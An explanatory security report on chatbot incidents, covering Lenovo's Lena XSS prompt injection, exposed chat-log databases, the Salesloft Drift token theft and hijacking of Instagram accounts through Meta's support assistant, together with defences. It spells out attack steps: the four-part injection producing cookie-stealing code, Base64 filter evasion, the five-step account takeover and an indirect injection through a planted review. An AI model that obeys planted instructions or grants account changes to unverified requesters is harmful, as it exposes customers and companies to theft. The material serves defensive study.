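Lena answers customers' questions on the website of the computer maker Lenovo. In July 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that a single request of about 400 characters could make it produce code that stole session cookies. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) divides the request into four parts:

1. An ordinary question about a laptop's specifications.
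2. Instructions to write the answer in HTML, JSON (a format programs use to exchange data) and plain text, in the order Lenovo's server expected.
3. Instructions to include an image from an address that didn't exist, with code to run when it failed to load.
4. A final demand to show the image because it was important to the customer's decision.

The third part used a normal HTML feature that lets a page specify what the browser does when an image fails to load, such as displaying a replacement. The attack relied on the image failing, which made the browser run code that read the page's cookies and sent them to an outside server as part of a web address.

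Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history, so the code ran whenever someone opened the conversation. At first only the attacker did, and received their own cookies. But the attacker could then ask for a human agent. When the agent opened the chat, the image failed to load again and the agent's browser sent out their cookies. The handover turned self-XSS into stored XSS. It also removed much of the waiting involved in blind XSS, since the attacker could prompt an employee to open the transcript.

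Cybernews demonstrated that Lena would write the code and that opening the conversation sent out active session cookies. The researchers say that an agent's cookies were sent out too after a handover, but they give no details of any particular agent's session. They don't report logging in with a stolen cookie, but write that an attacker who did might see other customers' current and past chats.

The researchers also suggested that an attacker might run system commands, install a backdoor and move to other computers on Lenovo's network, but added, "We didn't attempt any of this." Code in a web page normally can't run commands on the computer, so the attacker would need another flaw or help from the agent to do these things. Cybernews' other suggestions, such as a fake login page or a pop-up urging the agent to download an update, are more plausible because they require only control of the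 page.

The researchers reported the flaw on 22 July, the day they found it, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had mitigated the flaw by 18 August, 27 days after the report. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, also has the date 18 August.

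Lenovo confirmed the XSS flaw in a statement to Cybernews. It said it had promptly assessed the risk and taken corrective action, and it thanked the researchers for letting it deploy a fix without putting customers at risk. In the quoted statement, Lenovo didn't say what it had changed or whether it had looked for earlier attacks. ITPro also asked Lenovo for comment but had received no reply by publication.

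Cybernews soon reported a similar flaw in the website chatbot of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots to other companies. According to Willing (2025) in *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, Yellow.ai fixed the flaw without acknowledging the researchers' report. The company later said the researchers had attacked an experimental demonstration on its corporate website, and that its production systems had different security settings. The researchers didn't know whether the chatbots of Yellow.ai's customers were vulnerable.

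Cybernews called the Yellow.ai flaw reflected XSS, but SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* describes the attacker triggering HTML from earlier during a later conversation with a human agent. That would require the system to save the code, as in stored XSS.

### From a harmless image to an administrator's account

A commissioned test can follow a chain of flaws further than an uninvited tester safely can. Norak (2026), writing for the security company Quarkslab, describes an exercise in which testers started with a low-privileged account on a customer's live system and took over an administrator's account. Quarkslab doesn't name the customer and demonstrates the attack on a copy it built around an invented medical assistant, so outsiders can't check the original findings. The copy does show how an attacker can combine the flaws.

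The chatbot had no effective limit on messages, so the testers used a tool called Spikee to send it a large set of prepared attack prompts. They noticed in the results that the chatbot would include an image in its answer on request. An attacker could use this to send a summary of a patient's medical data to an outside server, but would first have to trick the patient into entering the request.

The testers next asked a simple health question and told the chatbot to end its answer with HTML containing JavaScript, which the page ran. The site had no proper Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that limits which scripts, images and other content the browser may load or run on a page. Its login cookie also lacked the HttpOnly setting, which prevents JavaScript from reading a cookie. The testers could now steal a session, although at this stage it could only be their own.

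The site had no button for sharing a chat, but each chat had a predictable address, and the server didn't check whether the person opening the chat owned it. The testers could therefore plant code in their own chat and send the link to someone else with an account. When an administrator opened the link, the code sent out the administrator's login token, which the recipient could use to take over the platform.

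If the testers had reported these flaws one at a time, the customer might reasonably have considered some of them minor. Yellow.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP) Policy*, for example, generally excludes self-XSS, missing HttpOnly settings and weaknesses in a CSP, all of which appeared in Quarkslab's chain. The missing ownership check made them much more serious, so a report about any of them should explain whether an attacker can get the code into someone else's browser.

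### Which repair breaks which link

Cybernews advises companies to allow only approved characters in customers' messages. This is a weak defence on its own because the model can produce the dangerous characters itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chatbot in which the request contained code in Base64, a way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter looking for HTML in the request would have found none, but the model decoded the code and the page ran it.

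The more reliable repairs come after the model has written its answer:

| Repair | Link it breaks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Display the answer as plain text | The browser turns the answer into HTML | The chatbot can still write false or unwanted text |
| Remove dangerous HTML | Code reaches the page | An image can leak data if the filter allows outside images |
| Set a strict CSP | The browser runs the code or contacts an unapproved server | Data can leave through an approved server |
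| Mark session cookies HttpOnly | Code reads the cookie | Code can still act through the victim's open page |
| Check who owns each chat | Another customer opens the attacker's chat | A support agent can still open it legitimately |

The first repair, usually called escaping or output encoding, replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as text and doesn't treat as HTML. Modern web frameworks do this automatically, so a developer may have to turn the protection off to display a chatbot's HTML. In React, a popular framework, the option to do this is called "dangerouslySetInnerHTML".

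A deployer that needs formatted answers can use a sanitiser, a program that removes dangerous HTML and keeps the rest. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends DOMPurify and warns that changing the text after cleaning it can undo the protection. Sanitisers also have flaws. CIRCL's *CWE-79*, a database page from Luxembourg's computer emergency team, includes a June 2026 advisory about a way to get executable HTML past DOMPurify.

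OWASP recommends a CSP only as an additional layer, because it is easy to set up wrongly. In Lena's case, a strict policy could have blocked the code attached to the image, and restrictions on outside servers could have stopped the browser from sending the cookies out. But a list of approved servers can go out of date, as Salesforce's had before ForcedLeak.

HttpOnly would have stopped the cookie theft in both cases, but the code would still have run on the agent's page, where it could read a customer's details from the screen or send requests as the agent. MDN's *Secure cookie configuration* also recommends Secure, which restricts a cookie to encrypted connections, and SameSite, which limits when other websites can cause the browser to send it. Neither prevents code already running on the page from reading a cookie. Short expiry times give a thief less time to use a stolen cookie.

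Quarkslab considers the unsafe display of answers the most important flaw to fix, and advises treating the model as untrusted. The deployer or vendor has to apply this rule everywhere an answer appears, including the agent's screen, emailed transcripts and administrators' logs. OWASP recommends encoding text as close as possible to the point of display, because the right method depends on where the text will go. Encoding at that point also protects against code saved before the repair, whereas a filter that checks only new answers would leave old transcripts dangerous to open.

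## Exposed chat records and stolen vendor access

Old transcripts are a risk even if nobody has planted code in them, because they contain whatever customers told the company. Outsiders have reached millions of them without tricking any model. Some companies left a database open to anyone on the internet. Others used a weak password or didn't check whether a visitor was allowed to see a particular record. Thieves have also stolen a chatbot vendor's access to its clients' systems and used it to copy the clients' records.

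### What builds up behind a chatbot

Customers often tell a chatbot more than the task requires. Someone booking a washing machine repair may give their address, mention when the house will be empty and complain about their landlord, and all of it usually stays in the transcript. A voice assistant may also save a recording of the call.

Companies other than the deployer often hold a copy of the chat records. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) describes the chatbot vendor as an extra link between a customer and the company they contact. The vendor, WotNot, reportedly had 3,000 clients and left 346,381 files in open storage, including identity documents, CVs and medical records.

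Vendors also store access tokens. If a shop wants its chatbot to save enquiries in its customer database, it has to give the vendor's software access to that database, usually with an OAuth token, a string that lets one program use another service without a password. The vendor keeps the token and uses it whenever the chatbot saves or looks up data. A vendor with hundreds of clients may hold hundreds of tokens, so one break-in at the vendor can give a thief access to many companies' systems.

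### Sears Home Services

In February 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases of conversations with customers of Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company. The databases had no password or encryption, so anyone with a web browser could open them. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (2026), he lists 2,116,011 chat transcripts, 207,381 scheduling logs and 1,442,577 audio recordings, dating from 2024 to 2026.

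These add up to about 3.77 million files, which Fowler gives as 3.7 million. Several news reports called all of them chat logs, although nearly two in five were audio recordings. Nobody has published the number of customers affected, and the file total is a poor guide to it because one file contained 54,359 complete chats, while a single phone call could produce both a recording and a transcript.

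Fowler opened only a limited sample, which included names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, along with details of appliances and appointments. Some recordings ran for up to four hours because customers hadn't hung up and the system kept recording, picking up conversations unrelated to the repair.

Fowler warned that criminals can clone a voice from a short recording, but he presented this as a hypothetical risk. Fraud using only the text would be simpler, because someone who knows which appliance is broken and when the technician is due could easily pass for a Sears employee on the phone.

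Fowler reported the problem to Transformco, the parent company of Sears, and the databases were closed to the public the next day. He was told that his notice had gone to the person in charge of the chatbot, which was called Samantha, but that person never contacted him. He couldn't tell whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases, how long they had been open or whether anyone else had copied them. Only an internal investigation could answer the last question.

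Newer tools that build an app from a plain-language description can make this mistake easier. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some of these tools make new apps public unless the user changes a setting, and that search engines index many of these apps. One app that Axios checked displayed full, unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier.

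### Support chats in a middleman's storage

A transcript can also leak from a company the customer has never heard of. 302.ai, run by a Hong Kong company, is a middleman that gives users access to many AI models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, published in October 2026, describes an open storage folder containing 17.6 million of 302.ai's files. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but the folder also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some from the customer support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer.

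Cybernews found birth dates, contact details and home addresses in some of the logs, though it didn't say whether any belonged to the manufacturer's customers. Even a name could be enough to embarrass or blackmail someone who made this kind of purchase.

The manufacturer presumably used 302.ai to send its customers' questions to a model. If so, every message passed through an additional company, which kept a copy. Even if the manufacturer had deleted all its own transcripts, 302.ai would still have had its copies.

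Cybernews found the folder on 2 August, reported it on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September, four weeks later. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* calls this a prompt response, but Sears' databases were closed in a day. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had copied the files, and 302.ai hadn't answered its questions.

### McDonald's hiring chatbot

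Olivia, a chatbot from the vendor Paradox.ai, talks to people applying for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. It serves applicants instead of customers, but otherwise works much like a support chatbot. It collects contact details, saves the conversation and lets an employee take over. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the hiring website, McHire.

The researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire in June 2025 after seeing complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how they first tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because Olivia could only choose from prepared replies. They found the records behind the chatbot much easier to reach.

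The login page for restaurant owners had a small link for Paradox staff. Carroll and Curry entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. Its only employees were Paradox staff, so the login alone didn't reveal any real applicants.

They then applied for a job at the test restaurant and opened their application as the restaurant's administrators. The browser's request for the application contained a record number, roughly 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server sent them a real applicant's details without checking whether they were entitled to see them. Quarkslab's testers exploited the same omission with chat addresses. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

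Each record could include a name, email address, phone number and home address, along with the history of the application. It also contained a token for logging in as the applicant, which gave access to the original chat messages.

Carroll and Curry put the number of applicants whose data could be accessed at more than 64 million, which matches the number of chat records. This is probably too high. Paradox.ai wrote in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records weren't tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If that is right, fewer than about 32 million records contained personal information, and the number of people could be lower still because some may have applied more than once. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded contained personal details, but seven is too few to test Paradox.ai's claim.

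Carroll and Curry couldn't find a public address for reporting security flaws, so they emailed "random people" until they reached the right ones. They sent their report to both companies at 5:46 pm on 30 June. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later, and by 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. Paradox told them the following evening that it had resolved the issues. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said the repair took place on the day of the report. Paradox said the repair took a few hours, so the researchers may have received confirmation a day late.

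Paradox said that only the researchers had viewed applicants' information. According to its records, nobody else had used the test account since 2019, but Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved the same information. To rule out earlier misuse, Paradox would also have had to check requests from real restaurants' accounts. Its penetration tests had missed the flaw, and it promised to publish a security contact address and start a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

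Large technology companies make similar mistakes. *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025) relays a report that users of Meta's general-purpose chatbot could see other people's private prompts and the answers. The researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found the flaw while studying how users edit their prompts, and received $10,000 for reporting it. Meta fixed it in 29 days and found no evidence of malicious use.

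### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, on their websites to answer visitors and collect enquiries. Many connected it to their customer databases at Salesforce. In 2025 an intruder stole the tokens for these connections. This account of the main events draws on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security company Mandiant, and on *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory by Google's investigators.

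| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder enters Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, and downloads material |
| By 8 August | The intruder enters Drift's cloud systems and takes clients' access tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to copy data from clients' Salesforce databases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens |
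| 28 August | Google's investigators warn that the theft affects other Drift connections |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still off |

Salesforce's servers accepted the tokens as genuine, so the intruder didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. After copying the data, the intruder searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services such as Amazon's. Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to find ways into other systems.

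Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company that had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed account of the breach of its own records. The intruder entered its Salesforce database on 12 August and explored it for several days. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide it. The cases included customers' correspondence with support and comments between employees, so a customer could be affected without having used the chatbot.

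Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys in support cases, but customers sometimes paste them in. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. Customers may also have pasted in keys for other companies' services, and Cloudflare urged them to replace any credentials they had shared.

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had cancelled the tokens, and told its customers on 2 September. (A later section covers the legal deadlines for such notices.)

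Salesloft first said that clients who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and they advised clients to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Clients who had relied on Salesloft's first notice might have left stolen tokens active for several more days.

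Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of them may not have been breached, because some stolen tokens didn't work. Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the intruder tried one of Okta's tokens. In *The Salesloft incident*, Okta says the attempt failed mainly because its Salesforce database accepted connections only from certain network addresses, which didn't include the intruder's.

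In March 2026, the merged company Clari + Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift.

### Keeping fewer records and restricting access

Deleting old conversations limits the damage from all three kinds of leak. Fowler's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* recommends collecting less data and limiting how long it is kept. Sears' files went back to 2024, and it is hard to see why a repair company would need a recording of a completed booking for that long. A company may need to keep some evidence in case of a dispute, but it can often save the outcome, such as an agreed refund, and delete the conversation. It also has to make sure that its vendor and any middleman delete their copies.

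Redaction removes sensitive details from the records that remain. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions that appear to contain personal data before saving them. A repair company can't do that with a customer's address because it needs the address to make the booking, but it could mask the address in the transcript afterwards. Keys and card numbers are fairly easy to find because they follow regular patterns. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare built tools to search for such patterns, and a company could run similar tools whenever it saves a support case. Software is more likely to miss a remark about an illness or a divorce. Redacting a transcript also leaves the recording unchanged, so the recording needs to be edited separately or deleted sooner.

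Encryption would have helped Sears. Fowler says he moves on from encrypted files because he can't read them. But encryption wouldn't have stopped Carroll and Curry or the Drift intruder, because software normally decrypts records for anyone it accepts as an authorised user.

McHire's record-number flaw can be fixed by checking permission on every request, so that a restaurant's account can open only the applications sent to that restaurant. BeyondMachines' *McDonald's AI hiring platform found to be vulnerable* also recommends avoiding sequential record numbers. Random numbers would have stopped anyone from collecting millions of records by counting down, but they don't replace the permission check.

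Cloudflare recommends giving each vendor's token only the access its connection needs. A chatbot that just passes on enquiries needs permission to add records, but not to read every old support case. Expiry dates on access tokens give limited protection if an intruder also steals refresh tokens, as the Drift intruder did, because these can be used to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week, but the intruder was in its database for less than five days, so weekly replacement might not have prevented the theft.

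Restricting a token to the vendor's network addresses worked for Okta. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't do this because they have to set it up by hand with each vendor's help. The restriction may also fail if the thief works from inside the vendor's systems, which the Drift intruder had entered. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the vendor's software, so that the token alone is useless on a thief's computer. The article followed a similar theft of tokens from Gainsight, another supplier of business software, in autumn 2025.

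Vendor audits can find some of these weaknesses, but passing one doesn't guarantee security. Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed two security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked how this was possible given the 123456 password, Paradox replied that its contractors hadn't been held to the same standards as the company at the time, and that this had since changed.

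Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

A deployer should ask whether an audit covers contractors and test accounts, and who removes unused accounts. Since late 2023, Okta has required its most important software suppliers to support central login, automatic removal of old accounts and detailed access logs, but it says some still fall short. A small shop has less bargaining power, but it can still ask its vendor where transcripts are stored and when they will be deleted, and it can disconnect the chatbot from any system the chatbot doesn't need.

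## Chatbots that can change customer accounts

A chatbot that can change customer accounts can give a stranger control of a customer's account if nothing checks who is asking, even if the chatbot never leaks a transcript. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts this way through a support assistant that Meta had built to help people who couldn't log in.

### Excessive agency and the confused deputy

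A chatbot has excessive agency when it can do more than its task requires. For example, the travel-booking agent in Tenable's test cut a price to $0. It had to read prices to book trips, but it didn't need to be able to change them.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. A chatbot that tracks parcels needs access to every customer's orders, because any customer may ask about theirs, so that access isn't excessive. But if the chatbot opens Ana's order at Ben's request, it becomes a confused deputy, because Ben isn't authorized to see that order. Reducing the chatbot's access limits the harm from such a mistake, but preventing it requires checking which customer the chatbot is acting for.

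Neither problem requires prompt injection, which makes a model depart from its deployer's instructions. An attacker who asks a recovery chatbot for a password reset is requesting a service the deployer built it to provide, and may type exactly what the real owner would. A filter that checks the message text can't detect that the sender is someone else.

### What Meta's assistant could do

Meta launched its AI support assistant worldwide in March (Meta, 2026). On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords, change privacy and profile settings, and report scams, and Meta planned to add these actions on Instagram later. Meta had already begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram. The product page, *Customer support*, also listed changing a user's contact information.

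Customers did need a faster way to recover their accounts. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes the security blog Cybersecguru, which wrote that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. But locked-out customers are also the hardest to serve safely, because they can't prove who they are by logging in.

### How the takeovers worked

Attackers shared videos of the method on Telegram, a messaging service. KrebsOnSecurity and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot into granting access*, describe these steps:

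1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the victim's home. This was meant to avoid setting off Instagram's automatic protections.
2. They requested a password reset for the victim's account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. They asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was their own.
4. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker typed the code into the chat.
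5. The assistant displayed a button for resetting the password, and the attacker chose a new one.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* describes a video of a short request in which the attacker gave the victim's username and the new email address, promised to send the code and said thank you. Franceschi-Bicchierai confirmed that the mailbox shown in another video had received a code.

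The code made the procedure look secure, but it proved only that the attacker could open the new mailbox. The system needed to check whether that mailbox belonged to the account's owner.

In its March announcement, Meta had described another AI system that could stop a takeover by detecting a login from a new location followed by a password change and profile edits. The VPN would have hidden the change of location.

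The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Early reports also listed the Obama White House's dormant account, but Meta disputed this, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers during AI chatbot attacks* (2026). Other targets had short usernames, such as first names and country names, which thieves can resell. The hackers told their Telegram followers that the usernames they had taken were worth more than $500,000.

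### Six weeks and 20,225 accounts

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 affected people, including 30 in Maine. That averages about 460 a day, although the attacks may have come in bursts.

The figure of 20,225 hijacked Instagram accounts is more likely a maximum, although Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* treats it as the actual number and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* treats it as a minimum. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted the 37 users there. It included accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner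 hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Meta called the result an upper bound because some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is the most accounts without two-factor authentication that attackers could have entered. The total would leave out any hijacked accounts that had it turned on.

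The starting date is also uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take over Instagram accounts* mentions talk of the flaw on Telegram since March, while Neowin's *People found a way to trick Meta's AI into handing over Instagram accounts* dates the attacks to February. Neowin also cites complaints about unrequested reset emails, but these are weak evidence because anyone who knows a username can usually trigger one from the login page. Some of the early talk may concern a different flaw. In *Meta's AI support feature allows Instagram accounts to be stolen*, parable (2026) recalls one from February that revealed the email address and phone number behind any Instagram account.

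That post, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, described the method for any Meta employees who might be reading and urged the company to turn the assistant off. By then, parable wrote, attackers had used the flaw to take more than 100 valuable accounts. Neither Meta's notice nor the news coverage mentions anyone reporting the flaw to the company before the attacks began. Someone may have reported it privately, but the people who discussed the method on Telegram had good reason to keep it from Meta, because they could sell the accounts they stole.

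parable also suggested a way to find the victims, which was to search for accounts that the assistant had "recovered" and whose usernames had changed soon afterwards. Had Meta run such a search every day, it might have noticed the thefts weeks earlier.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a password and a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta's notice states that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on 2FA. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers also admitted that the method failed on every account with 2FA, and even codes sent by text message would probably have been enough to stop it.

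Other reports contradict this. Quartz (2026) wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass 2FA. It attributed its account of the attack to TechCrunch, but neither TechCrunch article discussed here mentions 2FA. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed a UI button* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, said someone had taken over a secondary account despite 2FA.

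Much of the confusion probably comes from treating a password reset as a takeover. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to explain that attackers could request resets for accounts with 2FA but didn't get into them. An owner who received a stream of reset emails, or found that their password no longer worked, could reasonably believe that someone had taken the account. Early warnings were also ambiguous. The researcher ZachXBT wrote that the assistant could reset passwords "to any user without 2FA". The forum user Kissaki pointed out that this can mean either that the users had no 2FA or that the reset skipped it.

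Meta had reason to play down the flaw and the hackers had reason to exaggerate it, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that 2FA prevented most takeovers. Wong's secondary account is the main counterexample, but it isn't clear that the attacker used the assistant to get into it.

### Whether the first fix held

According to its notice, Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May and that day disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from its live systems and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It also made the owners of potentially affected accounts pass a security check before logging in. Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem.

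More users said on Tuesday that they had lost accounts. TechCrunch also saw members of a Telegram channel advertise usernames for sale and claim that the method still worked. Android Authority reported one explanation from Telegram users, that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and attackers could still reach the assistant with their own scripts. If so, Meta made a common mistake, because only the server can enforce such a block.

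But Koebler (2026), in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety" allegedly linked to privacy risks*, reported on Monday that other hackers, in several hacking channels, said the method had stopped working. Some of the later complaints may have come from owners who noticed an earlier theft only on Tuesday, or may have been prompted by the password reset emails that Meta itself was sending that week. TechCrunch warned that it was hard to tell whether all the accounts had been stolen with the same technique.

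Meta's letter to Nebraska is better evidence than the claims on Telegram, because it describes specific changes and a company lawyer signed it. But Meta wrote it five days after the event, and it doesn't address the reports from Tuesday. Outsiders can say only that nobody has publicly demonstrated a takeover through the assistant after 31 May.

Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other services. Android Authority later cited internal documents, obtained by the New York Times, which suggested that Meta had paused only the Instagram password-recovery experiment, not AI support in general.

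### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Early reports said that attackers had tricked the chatbot, and experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) called the attack prompt injection. Meta, however, told the attorneys general in writing that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

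These explanations call for different repairs. If the attackers manipulated the model, Meta would need to make it harder to manipulate, with more training, a stricter system prompt or a guardrail. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, expects that to fail. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic but can't block all the others, and that LLM chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for the job, so Meta should take away the chatbot's power to change accounts. (A later section examines whether defences can block injection in general.) If Meta's explanation is right, engineers can add the missing check and bring the assistant back with the same model.

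The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. A takeover required both the assistant to pass on a stranger's email address and the software behind it to accept that address. Meta's claim that the tool worked properly makes sense if "the tool" means only the conversation and the model was never meant to check the address. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about LLMs, also thought the attack hardly counted as an injection, but he blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed takeovers. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

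An engineer could locate the fault by sending the recovery software the same request without the chatbot, using an address that doesn't match the account. If the software sent a reset link, any program that used the software would have the same flaw, with or without an LLM. If it rejected the request, the chatbot must have had some extra authority. Meta's notice implies that the flaw was in the recovery software but doesn't report such a test.

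Ordinary code, rather than the model, should check whether a request is authorized. Code that compares two email addresses gives the same result however an attacker words the request. If a well-trained model wrongly approved one malicious request in a hundred, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Security specialists distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. A chatbot that has verified a user's identity still needs a rule about which accounts that user may change. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told CPO Magazine that authorisation is the harder and more important problem for AI agents.

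### The same refund tool built two ways

Suppose an online shop gives its chatbot a refund tool, and the model fills in the account to pay and the amount. The system prompt tells the model to refund only genuine purchases and never more than the customer paid.

Ben, who bought a $40 kettle, logs in and politely asks the chatbot to refund order 5002 to his account, saying that the $400 coffee machine arrived broken. The order is Ana's. If the model acts on his request, it calls the refund tool with Ben's account and $400, and the tool pays him. The tool has the shop's authority over every account and has used it on Ben's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. It also has excessive agency, because it can pay any amount to anyone, which a refund tool doesn't need to do.

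In a safer version, the model supplies only an order number. Ordinary code looks up everything else:

| What the code must establish | Where it finds the answer | Result for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The login session | Ben, whatever name he types in the chat |
| Whether the order is theirs | The order database | It refuses order 5002 and accepts the kettle |
| How much is left to refund | The price paid, less earlier refunds | $40 the first time, then nothing |
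| Whether an employee must approve | The shop's limits | $40 is within the limits |
| Where the money goes | The original payment record | The card Ben used for the kettle |

The shop might allow automatic refunds of up to $50 per order and $100 per customer each month. If P is the price paid, R the amount already refunded on the order and M the customer's automatic refunds that month, the code pays P − R only when

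0 < P − R ≤ 50 and M + (P − R) ≤ 100.

Larger refunds go to an employee. The numbers are arbitrary, but the shop can now calculate its worst case. If criminals controlled 1,000 customer accounts, they could obtain at most $100,000 a month in automatic refunds, and only for real purchases.

The code must check the limits and record the payment as a single step. Otherwise Ben could send two requests at the same moment, R would be zero when the code checked each one, and he would receive $80 for a $40 kettle.

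The checks should also be inside the refund function. If they are only in the chatbot's software, another program that calls the function can skip them. Meta's mention of a separate code path suggests that something similar may have happened at Instagram, although the company hasn't published the details. Reusing a harmless step in a different setting can also be dangerous. Sending a code to a new email address can catch typing errors when a logged-in user adds the address, but it doesn't show that someone who is locked out owns the account.

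### Attacks that remain

Ben can still falsely claim that the kettle arrived broken, because the code can confirm that he bought it but not what condition it arrived in. Shops had this problem long before chatbots, and the monthly limit at least keeps the losses small.

A thief who steals Ana's session cookie, as in the Lenovo attack, also passes the identity check. Sending refunds only to the original card makes the theft much less profitable. This protection fails if the chatbot can also change the card, so the shop has to consider the chatbot's tools together. Changing a card or an email address should require a fresh login, even if the customer is already in a chat.

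Indirect prompt injection also remains possible. Suppose Ana has just bought a $30 toaster and asks the chatbot how to clean it. To answer, the model reads a planted review of the toaster containing an instruction to refund her latest order. The session and the order are hers and the amount is within the limits, so every check passes and the shop issues a refund she didn't request. A confirmation screen would prevent this if ordinary code produced it, showed the real order and amount, and waited for Ana to press a button. The model shouldn't be able to write the screen's text or press the button. Stricter wording in the system prompt is no substitute, because it did not reduce misuse of the tool in the plugin study.

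If larger refunds are sent to an employee, attackers can also try to deceive that employee. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers can talk human support staff into giving them access to accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts, and it did* is therefore too confident in stating that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an email address. Before 2026, thieves who wanted valuable Instagram names sometimes bribed employees of phone companies. Employees need to apply the same ownership checks as the chatbot, and preferably should not be able to override them alone.

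### Customers who can't log in

The safer refund tool takes the customer's identity from the login session, but someone locked out of Instagram has no login session. Meta plans to check the email address against the account's existing information before it starts any reset. This would stop the attack in the videos, but it would also make the assistant no more useful than an ordinary "forgot password" link to someone who has lost access to their old mailbox.

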